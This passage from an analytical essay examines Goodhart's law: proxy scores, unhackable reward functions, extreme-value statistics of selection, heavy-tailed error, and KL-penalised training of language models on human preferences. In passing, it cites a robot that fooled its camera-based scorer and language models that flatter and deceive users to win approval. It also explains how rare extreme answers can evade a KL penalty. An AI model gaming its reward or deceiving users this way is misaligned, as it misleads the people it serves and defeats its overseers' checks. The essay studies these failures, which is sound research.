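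The theorems also describe what happens as optimising power grows without limit. One optimiser in the paper gives each state a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(k × score), where k is the power. Suppose there are a million equally likely states. All but one are worth 0.9 to people and also score 0.9. The last is a disaster, worth 0, but it scores 1. The probability that the optimiser picks the disaster rises from about 0.015% at k = 50 to about 2% at k = 100 and 99.8% at k = 200.

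### Scores that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter test, which applies to every step an optimiser might take as well as to its final choice. The test compares policies, which are rules, possibly with some randomness, for what an agent does in each situation. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and raising one can never lower the other.

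Some simplified scores never reverse the owner's preferences. For example, if a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner, a score that counts only the attic and bedroom never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms, although it often leaves a tie. A score that counts only the attic does cause a reversal, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Giving each room a score of 1 also causes no reversal when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, however, the owner prefers a clean kitchen (3) to a clean attic and bedroom (2.5), while the score ranks them the other way.

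The two-room score passes only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can act at random, one plan might clean the attic for certain, while another cleans the kitchen for certain and the attic nine times out of ten. The first plan scores higher, 1 to 0.9, but the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. If the available policies include some policy together with every slight variation in its probabilities, then any unhackable pair of reward functions must either rank all the policies identically or include a trivial one that gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, and that the agent can reach every state. It also assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action, so that a policy's value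 is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. The result still holds when only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because each of these sets still contains some policy along with all its slight variations.

The proof is short if the agent may choose randomly between two policies at the start and follow the chosen one to the end. Suppose two non-trivial scores are unhackable. Then one policy is best on both scores and another is worst on both. If the agent follows the best policy with probability q and the worst one otherwise, both scores rise steadily with q. Any other policy ties with one of these mixtures on the first score, at q = α, and with one on the second, at q = β. If α and β differed, the mixture with q halfway between them would beat that policy on one score and lose to it on the other, which contradicts the assumption. So α equals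 β for every policy, and both scores rank the policies in the same order. An agent whose choices depend only on its current situation can't make one random choice at the start and stick to it, so Skalse and colleagues use a longer argument for that case.

Any difference between μ and λ makes the score hackable wherever an agent can vary M and H independently. With μ = 0.5 and λ = 1, giving up 1.5 units of H for 1 unit of M raises the score by 0.25 but lowers combined utility by 0.5. The same weights recovered 82% of the shortfall on the quarter circle, so a hackable score can still be much better than the one it replaces.

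The exact weight matters less when the list of options is fixed. Among the five headlines, every weight between about 0.43 and 0.8 gives the same ranking, C, B, D, A, E, so an editor whose true λ is 0.5 loses nothing if the score uses 0.7. At exactly 0.8, A and E tie and nothing else changes, so the score is unhackable but not equivalent to the editor's own ranking. Skalse and colleagues use the same idea to prove that any reward function on a finite set of policies has an unhackable, non-equivalent and non-trivial partner. They shift the weights gradually and stop when two policies tie, before any pair has swapped places.

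*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition to this second theorem: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies and the true reward prefers the first, any other non-trivial reward must either agree or reverse the order. This correction is minor, but there is a more practical doubt. According to Skalse's own blog summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, the partner exists because one can change a reward function very slightly without changing a finite ranking, which is little help to someone who wants a much simpler score than the true one.

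Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts every reversal equally, including tiny ones and ones that no optimiser would come across. They suggest ignoring reversals in which the true values differ by less than some amount ε. For weighted sums, the limit on the shortfall can serve as ε, because the same argument works for any two options. If H runs from 0 to 1 and the weight is wrong by 0.1, the true values in a reversal can differ by at most 0.1.

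*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relaxes the test differently, by applying the definition only to the policy selected using the score and a reference policy. If the reference is the starting policy, hackability means that the selected policy is worse than the starting one.

How often hackable scores do harm is an empirical question. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine flawed scores in four simulated environments. Some had what the paper calls misweighting, where the score includes the same things as the true reward but gives them different relative importance, such as how much a short commute matters compared with gentle acceleration. Others measured the wrong thing or covered too small an area. By Skalse and colleagues' count, five of the nine led to reward hacking. The scores were flawed by design, so five in nine is not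 an estimate of how often ordinary scores fail.

Even the right weights would not protect people from an optimiser that predicts badly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers an agent that has the correct reward but a wrong model of its environment. Reversals are again almost unavoidable when the set of policies is large. A site with a perfect formula could still run the wrong headline because it mispredicted the clicks.

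### Ratings as a proxy

So far the score has contained H itself, but in practice it contains a person's rating of H or a program's prediction of that rating. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), human feedback can be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context. Averaging many ratings reduces the noise but does not remove a weakness the raters share.

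*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a shared weakness. The learned reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an answer is, s measures an irrelevant feature that raters tend to favour, and α is how well the reward matches acceptability. Suppose a plain answer has q = 0.9 and s = 0.2, and a flashy one has q = 0.6 and s = 0.9. The flashy answer gets the higher reward whenever α is below 0.7. The paper constructs an example in which training on such a reward lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward looked predictive during training.

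Optimisation can also make the ratings less reliable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a high reward typically goes with real quality early in training, but superficial signs of quality dominate the score later. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that learned to place itself between a camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, which fooled the model scoring it. Neth gives the example of language models that flatter and deceive users because users like the results.

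Whether a manipulable rating is worth including depends on how much of the limited resources manipulation uses. Let G be anything that impresses raters without improving quality, such as a confident tone. Suppose the ratings measure H + G, people value M + H, and G draws on the same resources as M and H, so that M² + H² + G² = 1. Maximising M + H + G sets all three at 0.577 and gives a utility of 1.155, compared with 1.000 from ignoring the ratings. This recovers 37% of the shortfall.

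Now suppose impressing the raters is easier than satisfying them, so that putting all resources into G would earn c rating points and putting them all into H would earn 1. Utility becomes 2/√(2 + c²). It drops below 1 once c exceeds about 1.41, and the site would then do better to maximise clicks and ignore the ratings. At c = 2, utility is 0.82. The comparison is specific to this frontier, but the dependence on c is likely more general, and c probably rises as optimisers get better at finding what raters fall for.

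In 2022 Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care. They still recommended that developers treat a learned reward as a way to produce a policy, and check the policy itself before deploying it.

### People without a fixed exchange rate

Everything above assumes that λ exists, but for some pairs of options, people may be unable to say which is better or that the two are equally good. This objection is more serious than the possibility that someone may value H more when it is scarce. In that case the exchange rate varies from point to point, but a curved utility function can represent this, and the person can still rank every pair of options.

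Kloumann and Tygert (2020) argue in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* that no single number can represent what people want from an algorithm. Some people understand fairness as equal treatment under the same rules and others as equal outcomes, and a policy generally can't deliver both. Pareto optimality doesn't resolve this, because there are many Pareto optima and choosing among them is itself the question of fairness. They allow that one number may be enough for a simple task such as controlling a robot vacuum cleaner.

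Their examples show that people disagree and that ideals conflict, but not that the ideals are incomparable, since one person could hold both and still rank every compromise between them. A designer serving many people still faces much the same difficulty, because the group has not agreed on a λ even if each member has one.

Much of the analysis still holds with only a partial ordering. Suppose the people involved would accept any weight from 0.2 to 1, and call one headline better than another only if it is better at every weight in that range. Headline B is best at the lower weights and C at the higher ones, so neither is better than the other. But A is worse than B at every weight, so the click-maximiser is wrong to choose A even though no single headline is best overall. The size of the mistake ranges from 5 at a weight of 0.2 to 50 at a weight of 1.

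We can also still say that some switches make things worse. A switch from B or C to A does so at every acceptable weight. A switch from D or E to A makes things worse at some weights and better at others, so we can't say whether it is a deterioration overall. Actual Balance can still be used because, as Neth notes, the ranking it relies on need not be complete. It is less clear that Minimal Balance can be used, because a partial ordering may not have a best state. The theorem that optimisers drive omitted attributes to their floors still holds, since it doesn't depend on people's utility.

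A safe score is easier to find when some policies are incomparable. Skalse and colleagues' theorem assumes that the true reward ranks every pair of policies. If people instead agree only on the comparisons that hold at every weight from 0.2 to 1, a score whose weight μ is in that range never reverses a comparison they agree on, even when the agent can randomise. The designer has to find the range but can then use any weight in it.

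The wider the range of weights people accept, the fewer grounds they have for objecting to the proxy's choice. If they insist only that more clicks and more accuracy are both good, and accept every positive weight, they can reject only dominated headlines. That rules out headline E but not headline A, because no other headline has as many clicks. Someone who believes that clicks and accuracy are wholly incomparable therefore has no ground for saying that the click-maximiser chose badly.

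## How often the two best options differ in a sample

An optimiser on the quarter circle can reach every point of the frontier, but many optimisers only choose from a batch. A news site might draft 100 headlines and run the one with the most clicks. Luck then partly determines whether that headline also has the highest combined utility. Suppose n options are drawn independently, and M and H follow normal distributions with a correlation of ρ (rho). Both are now measured in standard deviations from their averages, and λ is rescaled to match.

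The covariance of M with U = M + λH is 1 + λρ, and the variance of U is 1 + 2λρ + λ². The correlation between M and U is therefore

r = (1 + λρ)/√(1 + 2λρ + λ²).

This formula holds even when the variables aren't normally distributed. Among the five headlines, ρ is about −0.62, and half a click per mark converts to a λ of about 0.77. The formula then gives r = 0.65, which matches the correlation between M and U reported earlier.

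### Two or three options

With two options, M and U agree on the winner if the option with more M also has more U. The two differences, in M and in U, are themselves normal variables with correlation r. We can picture them as the shadows that a randomly pointing arrow casts on two axes, where the angle θ between the axes satisfies cos θ = r. The shadows have opposite signs when the arrow falls in one of two wedges, each of angle θ, out of a full turn of 2π. The chance of divergence is therefore θ/π, and the chance of agreement is

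1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

At λ = 1, r simplifies to √((1 + ρ)/2).

| ρ | r at λ = 1 | Agreement, 2 options | Agreement, 3 options | Agreement drops below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 67% | 53% | 4 options |
| 0 | 0.71 | 75% | 64% | 7 options |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 83% | 76% | about 29 options |

A random pick would match the option people value most half the time with two options and a third of the time with three, so even a fairly high correlation (r) between the proxy and what people value improves only modestly on chance.

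### Larger samples

There is no simple formula for larger n, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page on the statistics of extreme values, gives simulated figures. At r = 0.25, the same option comes top on both quantities 58% of the time with two options, 18% with ten and 11% with twenty. For a 50% chance that the same option comes top on both, the page estimates that the correlation must be 0.783 with 10 options, 0.846 with 20 and 0.910 with 100. The last column of the table uses these estimates.

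These values of r can also be expressed as weights, because r = 1/√(1 + λ²) when M and H are independent. With 10 options, anyone whose λ is above about 0.8 will disagree with the M-maximiser more often than not. With 100 options, the threshold falls to about 0.46.

In 1960 Sibuya proved that the maxima of two normal variables become independent as the sample grows, provided their correlation is below 1. The chance of agreement therefore tends to zero. A rough calculation shows why. When n is large, the best of n draws from a normal distribution is close to t = √(2 ln n). An option that comes top on both M and U must score about t standard deviations on each, so the two scores must add up to about 2t. Their sum has a variance of 2 + 2r, and the chance that it exceeds 2t is at most e^(−t²/(1 + r)), which equals n^(−2/(1 + r)). Multiplying by the number of options gives an upper limit of about

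n^(−(1 − r)/(1 + r)),

and this shrinks towards zero whenever r is below 1. Adding options gives more chances of finding one that is outstanding on both, but it also raises the standard on both, and the second effect wins.

The limit can fall very slowly as n grows. At r = 0.5 it is inversely proportional to the cube root of n, so a thousand times as many options only divides it by ten. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* describes the chance of agreement as approaching 1/n, which is too low for any positive correlation. With 20 options and r = 0.25, 1/n is 5%, but the simulated chance is 11%.

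Agreement is also a strict test, because an option that comes second on U fails it just as one that comes last does. The rank on U of the option with the most M shows how far apart the two orderings are. A concomitant is the second score of an option ranked by its first score, such as the U of the headline with the most clicks. In *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant of an Order Statistic*, David, O'Connell and Yang (1977) worked out how highly a concomitant ranks among all the second scores, and found that large-sample formulas need only small corrections even when n is modest. With 100 options and λ = 1, the option with the most M comes, on average, about 18th on U if ρ is −0.5, about 8th if ρ is 0 and about 4th if ρ is 0.5.

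Engineers who search large sets of designs use the same idea deliberately. *Ordinal Optimisation for the Gaussian Copula Model* (2019) describes "goal softening", which means accepting a good enough option to have a better chance of finding one. If M and H are independent and λ = 1, the most-clicked of 100 headlines is the best on U less than half the time, but it has about a three-in-four chance of being in the top tenth on U of all the headlines the site could have drafted.

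### What disagreement costs

To find the loss, we need the expected U of the option with the most M. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) gives a formula for this, which it credits to David and Galambos. For normal variables, the option's expected U is its expected M times the correlation between U and M, with both U and M measured in standard deviations from their means.

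Let E be the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is about 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. The option with the most M has an expected H of ρE and an expected U of (1 + λρ)E. The option with the most U has an expected U of √(1 + 2λρ + λ²) × E. The ratio of the first expected U to the second is r, so for every n, choosing on M captures a fraction r of the gain over an average option that choosing on U would bring.

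| ρ | n | Expected H, choosing on M | Expected U, choosing on M | Expected U, choosing on U | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10 | −0.77 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| −0.5 | 100 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| −0.5 | 1,000 | −1.62 | 1.62 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.04 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.77 | 2.31 | 2.67 | 0.36 |
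| 0.5 | 100 | 1.25 | 3.76 | 4.34 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.62 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.75 |

All the figures use λ = 1. When ρ is negative, a larger sample lowers expected H, but expected U still rises because the gain in M outweighs the loss in H at λ = 1. A larger sample lowers expected U only if λρ is below −1, which can't happen when λ is 1 or less because ρ can't be lower than −1. At λ = 3 and ρ = −0.5, expected U falls from −0.77 with 10 options to −1.62 with 1,000, and the M-maximiser does worse on average than someone who picks at random.

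These are averages, and a single choice can still turn out badly. At λ = 1 and ρ = −0.5, the option with the most M has a lower U than an average option about 20% of the time with 10 options, 8% with 100 and 3% with 1,000. As the sample grows, the option with the most M differs more often from the option with the most U and falls further short of it in U, but it is less often worse than an average option.

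The shortfall is easier to judge as a number of options. When M and H are independent and λ = 1, the most-clicked of 1,000 headlines has the same expected U as the best of about 56 chosen on U. If ρ is −0.5, the equivalent number falls to about 12. An editor who can score a few dozen headlines on U can therefore do about as well as a program that counts clicks for a thousand.

These results depend on the normal distribution, which makes extreme values very rare. Ledford and Tawn (1998), in *Concomitant tail behaviour for extremes*, investigated the limiting chance that the two best options are the same for a wider class of distributions, and it is not always zero. Suppose a few headlines get far more clicks than the rest, so that the chance of exceeding x clicks falls only as 1/x³, while accuracy is still normal and independent of clicks. The top headline's lead in clicks then tends to grow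 with the cube root of n. The spread in accuracy grows much more slowly, so in a large enough sample the most-clicked headline is almost certain to be the best on U as well, even though r is no higher than before. If instead H has the extreme values and M is normal, the best option is one with an extraordinary H, and choosing on M captures a shrinking share of the attainable gain as n grows.

### How many options are on the frontier

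The option with the highest U is on the Pareto frontier, which in a sample is usually short. Suppose M and H are independent, and sort the options by M, starting with the highest. The first is on the frontier. The second is on it if its H beats the first one's, which has a chance of 1/2. The kth is on it if it has the highest H of the first k, which has a chance of 1/k. The expected number of frontier points is therefore

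1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

or about 2.9 for 10 options, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. The argument works for any continuous distributions. Jacobovic and Zuk (2022) study the same points, which they call maxima, for samples with any number of independent criteria. Once an editor has marked 1,000 headlines for accuracy, the exact value of λ matters only for choosing among the seven or eight on the frontier.

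Sometimes one option comes top on both M and H, so the frontier has only one point. M and H are then noncompeting, and there is no divergence. *Probabilities of concurrent extremes* (2015) calls extremes "concurrent" when they belong to a single observation. The chance that one option comes top on both is 1/n if M and H are independent. The simulated chance for a correlation of 0.25 is given above.

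Negative correlations make the frontier longer, and when ρ = −1 every option is on it. However, looking only at options that somebody has already selected can make ρ seem more negative than it is. Suppose M and H have a correlation of 0.5 among all draft headlines, but the site publishes only those where M + H is above 4. Among the published headlines, the correlation is about −0.54, because a headline that scores low on either clicks or accuracy can pass the filter only if it scores high on the other. An editor who studied the site's archive would see a strong conflict between clicks and accuracy that is absent from the drafts. The ρ in the formula for r should therefore be the correlation among the options the optimiser chooses from.

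### Why the tails come apart

So far the frontiers in this section have come from chance alone. Gregory Lewis made this point for a general audience in *Why the tails come apart*. The fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the best, and the richest people tend to be clever but are not the cleverest. One possible explanation is that too much of a good thing becomes harmful, as when very tall basketball players lose agility. Lewis thinks such hidden trade-offs are common, but he doubts that they explain every case, because the pattern appears almost everywhere.

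His alternative starts with a scatter plot. When two quantities are correlated, the points form a rough ellipse, which is narrower when the correlation is stronger. An ellipse has no corner at its upper right, so its rightmost point is lower than its highest point. For two standardised normal quantities, the rightmost point's height above the centre is r times its horizontal distance from the centre, and r is also the fraction that an M-maximiser captures.

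Lewis also explains it by counting people. In his toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed (λ = 1 and ρ = 0). He imagines 10 people who are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and about 500 who are 3 above. The first group is richer on average. But the most conscientious of the 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, which gives a total of 5.5, while the most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 above, which gives 6. The richest person is therefore more likely to come from the larger group.

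A third, geometric version treats each set of standardised scores as a vector with one entry per person, so the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Predicting one score from the other means multiplying by that cosine. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so someone 4 standard deviations above average on one score will on average be 2 above on the other. This gap grows in proportion to how extreme the first score is. Lewis calls the cosine "R-square" and takes 0.5 to mean that one score accounts for half the variance in the other, but the cosine is r, so the share of variance is 0.25. His example still works, but the correlation in it is weaker than he suggests. With two options, the chance that the best one differs between the two scores is the angle divided by 180 degrees, which is one in three at 60 degrees.

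Lewis acknowledges that the bulges of the ellipse appear only if the sample is large enough to fill them in, and that a tighter correlation needs a larger sample. He also thinks the practical consequences are limited. If a donor's estimates rank one charity highest, some other charity is probably better, but the donor doesn't know which, so the top-ranked charity is still the best bet. This argument holds when the donor can't observe what the estimates miss, but it doesn't apply to a quality that people can judge. For example, an editor who reads the headlines can find the one that is better than the most-clicked headline.

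*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* warns against the opposite mistake of concluding that a quantity doesn't matter because the highest scorer on it isn't the best overall. Even with a correlation of 0.9999, the two will differ if the sample is large enough.

### Ranking a household's budgets

In the normal model, at any λ of 1 or less, a higher M always means a higher expected U. In a simulation of the household budget, this can stop being true near the top of the ranking, even when the score includes every good.

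As before, value is logarithmic and the agent may misjudge how much each good matters. The simulation draws the true value of each good from a lognormal distribution and multiplies it by a random error to get the agent's estimate. The logarithm of the error has a standard deviation of σ. About a third of the estimates are too high or too low by a factor of more than 2.7 when σ = 1, and by a factor of more than 20 when σ = 3. The agent ranks 1,000 random budgets by its own estimates, and the simulation records the true utility at each rank, averaged over many draws of the values and errors.

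At σ = 1, average true utility rises all the way up the agent's ranking. It is about −50 for the budget ranked 200th from the bottom and about −37 for the top-ranked budget. But the ranking is only a rough guide to any particular budget. A budget that the agent ranks 800th from the bottom has an even chance of being below about 750th in the true ranking, and a one-in-four chance of being below about 560th.

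At σ = 3, average true utility rises until about the 950th place and then drops sharply over the top 50. A household would do better on average with the budget at the 95th percentile than with the one its agent ranks highest. This is probably because the top budgets put a lot of money into goods the agent overrates and almost none into goods it badly underrates. When value is logarithmic, spending almost nothing on a good greatly lowers true utility.

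The drop is larger when the errors are large, when the goods have similar true values and when there are few goods. The effect of the number of goods may come from how the simulation draws its budgets. With many goods, nearly all of 1,000 random budgets will be mediocre by any standard, so the top-ranked one is not very extreme. An agent that searched the same space more thoroughly might encounter a drop that doesn't appear in the random sample.

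A related simulation uses rankings instead of estimated values. A person who cares about five quantities ranks 20 example situations, with small errors. The agent infers a utility function from this ranking and uses it to rank 1,000 new situations. In 100 repetitions, the agent's top choice was truly among the best 100 about a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth for a random pick. It was also among the worst 200 about a quarter of the time, compared with a fifth for a random pick, but with only 100 repetitions this second difference could easily be chance. The result is better evidence that the agent's top choice was unreliable than that it was more likely than a random pick to be bad.

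### Drops in true reward during training

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues ran a much larger experiment of this kind in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trying to collect as much reward as possible. They built several types of small simulated environments, including grids that an agent crosses square by square, grids with a cliff along one edge, branching trees of choices, and environments with random rules. In each environment, they drew two random reward functions and set a share of the values to zero. They used one function as the true reward and mixed in the other in increasing proportions to make ten proxies, which ranged from close to the true reward to almost unrelated to it.

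They then trained a policy on each proxy at increasing levels of optimisation pressure, from levels that left it close to random to levels that made it almost optimal for the proxy. Across 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then dropped as the pressure increased in 19.3% of cases.

A drop means that the final policy earned less true reward than some policy reached at a lower pressure, so this percentage doesn't correspond exactly to divergence, shortfall or deterioration. The final policy may still be much better than a random one, so a drop need not mean deterioration from the start. The other 80.7% of cases are not all successes, since true reward can climb steadily and still stop well short of the best attainable level.

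The count also includes drops of any size, and most were probably small. Karwowski and colleagues measured each drop as a share of the range between the worst and best possible true reward. In a follow-up experiment that varied the number of states in randomly generated environments, the fitted average was below 3% of that range.

Their geometric explanation treats each policy as a point in a many-sided solid, located by how often the policy takes each action in each state, and each reward function as a direction. While the policy is inside the solid, training moves it in the proxy reward's direction, and true reward also rises as long as the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along that face, which can lower true reward. The system that started inside the quarter circle gained and then lost combined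 utility in the same way. Each new face changes the policy's direction again, and later changes are more likely to reduce true reward.

If this account is right, drops should be more common when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger, and they were in the experiments. Drops were also less severe for agents that give little weight to future rewards. The number of states made no clear difference, so these results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger environments, although even the largest environments tested were tiny by practical standards.

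The 19.3% figure depends on how Karwowski and colleagues chose their cases. They mixed the rewards in ten steps, so close and distant proxies each make up a fixed share of the data. Drops would probably have been more common with only the most distant proxies, and rarer with only the closest. Over a third of the data points came from environments with random rules, and drops may be more frequent in some types of environment than in others. Real designers also don't draw reward functions at random. Their proxies may be closer to what they want than random ones, because they are trying to capture it, or further away, because they tend to leave out whatever is hard to measure.

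The two-option formula shows exactly how the range chosen for ρ affects the result. At λ = 1, M and U agree 66% of the time when ρ is drawn evenly from −1 to 0, and 84% of the time when it is drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Both calculations use the model correctly, but neither figure can be applied to headlines, cows or reward functions until someone has measured how M and H vary together in that setting.

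## When the score contains error

In most of the examples so far, the score has been exact and the trouble has come from what it leaves out. But even a news site that wants only clicks can be disappointed if it estimates them from a short trial, as in the earlier example. The score is then V + X, where V is the headline's true value and X is the error in the trial. A headline can score higher through luck in the trial without losing any of its true value.

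### Equal parts value and luck

Suppose the value V and the error X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among headlines that score t, V and X have the same mean, by symmetry. They add up to t, so the mean of V is t/2. A headline that scores 4 is therefore worth 2 on average, and the chance that it is worth less than the average headline is about 0.2%.

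*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula for normal variables. If the score is the sum of the true value V and an error X, the expected share of the score that comes from V is Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). That share is a half when V and X have the same standard deviation, and a fifth when the standard deviation of X is twice that of V.

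With 100 headlines and equal variances, the highest score is 3.55 on average and the winner's expected value is 1.77. A site that could see V directly would get 2.51. With 1,000 headlines, the highest score rises to 4.58 and the winner's expected value to 2.29, so the gap between score and value widens even though the value increases. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this gap with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

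We can also write an exact but incomplete score as the true value plus an error. If people value M + λH and the score is M, the error is −λH. This error usually depends on the value, because options with a high M + λH tend to have more H. Results that assume the error is independent of the value therefore don't automatically apply to qualities the score omits.

### Light and heavy tails

The normal case is reassuring because extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution. Among normal draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are above 5. If the chance of exceeding x instead falls as 1/x³, about half of the draws above 4 are also above 5. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function, and light-tailed otherwise.

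The most likely way to get a high score depends on the tails of the distributions of value and error. When both are normal, a headline that scores 8 is about nine million times as likely to combine a value of 4 with an error of 4 as to combine a value of 8 with no error, because two moderately rare draws are together far more likely than one extremely rare draw. With heavy tails, one huge draw is more likely than two large ones. If V and X have the same heavy-tailed distribution, V still averages t/2 among headlines that score t, but a typical high score is almost all value or almost all error, with equal probability.

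Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, ask what happens to V as the required score rises without limit. They assume that V and X are independent, and their answer has two halves:

- If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential, as with normal or bounded error, the expected value of the selected options keeps rising without limit, provided V itself has no upper limit.
- If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is heavier than V's by a wide enough margin, the expected value of the selected options returns to the average of all options.

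They call the second outcome "catastrophic Goodhart" because the selection ends up achieving nothing. The outcome is milder than the name suggests. When the error is independent of the value, a better option has at least as good a chance of passing any threshold as a worse one, so the options that pass are on average no worse than a random pick. The shortfall can still be large, and a site that was already running a good headline can end up worse off, but an editor who had been choosing at random would lose nothing on average.

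The two halves of the result describe what happens in the limit, and what happens before the limit can be quite different. Suppose V is normally distributed and trials are accurate, except that a glitch adds 10 to the score in one trial in 1,000. The error is bounded, so the first half of the result applies.

| Headlines tested | Expected value of the top scorer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.27 |
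| 1,000 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 2.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.24 |

With 100 headlines there is usually no glitch, and the site gets a very good headline. With 1,000 there is usually at least one glitch, and the site runs a glitched headline of ordinary quality. The site gets a good headline again only when the sample is far larger, such as a million, because there are then many glitched headlines to choose from.

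### Useless, harmful and infinitely harmful

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also treats the score as the sum of value and error, but examines the correlation between score and value among the highest-scoring options. The paper calls it a weak Goodhart's law when this correlation falls to zero, since raising the score further no longer helps, and a strong one when the correlation becomes negative, since raising the score then does harm.

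When value and error are both normally distributed, the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly. If value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain threshold. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so raising the threshold further makes the selected errors larger without changing the distribution of selected values.

The strong version appears when the error follows a power law. Suppose V is uniform between 0 and 1, and the error is never below 0.05 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.05/x)^2.5. About 8% of options score at least 1, and their average value is 0.94. About one in 4,000 scores at least 2, and the average value of these is 0.64. About one in 500,000 scores at least 10, and the average value of these is 0.52, compared with 0.5 for an option picked at random. Someone who settled for any option in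 the top 8% would do much better on average than someone who held out for the highest score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rule of thumb for cases where the error may have a thick tail. They suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/r² − 1) of the options, where r is the overall correlation between score and value. That is nearly half the options at r = 0.9 and about 14% at r = 0.99. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of at least 0.99995.

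Almost no score used in practice would pass this test. But the rule comes from particular thick-tailed cases, and in other cases in the same paper, error is much less of a problem. When value and error both follow power laws and value has the heavier tail, the correlation among top scorers tends to 1. In an example where error has the heavier tail, harm begins only when selection is as strict as about one option in four million. With normally distributed error, the only reason to stop searching is the effort it takes.

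### Error that depends on the value

Independence is a strong assumption. Thomas and Kwa expect it to fail for plans that an AI system proposes, because ambitious plans are likely both to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which selecting for high scores yields little value even though the error is light-tailed. An option's true value, V, is normal with standard deviation 1. If V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with standard deviation 2, and otherwise there is no error. The score is unbiased at every value of V, and its error is never heavy-tailed. But an option can score 10 without error only if V is 10, which practically never happens. A score of at least 10 is far more likely to come from an option with V between −1 and 1 and a very large positive error. The expected value of options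 scoring at least 10 is therefore about 0.6, whereas it would be about 2.1 if the same error applied at every value of V.

So making the score more accurate for the best options made selection worse, because those options no longer had errors that raised their scores. As the required score rises, the expected value tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say. An option with V = 1 needs a slightly smaller error than one with V = 0, and this advantage grows with the required score. Their main point still holds, because the expected value still stops rising.

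A small change makes selection worse than picking at random. If the error affects only options with V between −2 and −1, nearly all the highest scorers come from that range, and their expected value tends to −1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value, but its tail gets thicker as the value gets worse. The expected value of the top scorers then falls without limit.

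### Limiting drift from a base model

Developers of language models face this problem when they train on human preferences. They usually collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model, a program that predicts those choices and gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model is only reliable for answers like those it has seen, so developers usually add a KL penalty, which discourages the new model from drifting far from the base model they started with. Training maximises

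expected score − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the divergence that measured the cost of a mistaken household budget. Here it is the average of ln(p/p₀) over the new model's answers, where p is the probability of an answer under the new model and p₀ its probability under the base model.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under the base model, this penalty can fail completely. A model can then have an arbitrarily high expected score with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ under the base model, so that one answer in a trillion has an error above 10,000. If a new model gives such answers once in 1,000 times and otherwise behaves like the base model, the expected score rises by at least 10, with a KL of about 0.02. If instead one answer in 100,000 has an error above a million, the expected score still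 rises by at least 10, but the KL is only about 0.0003. If the score were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 10 would require a KL of at least 50.

The new model gives the same kind of answer as before almost all the time, so if value is light-tailed, its expected true value hardly changes and the rest of the gain in score is error. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if error is light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the best policy rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

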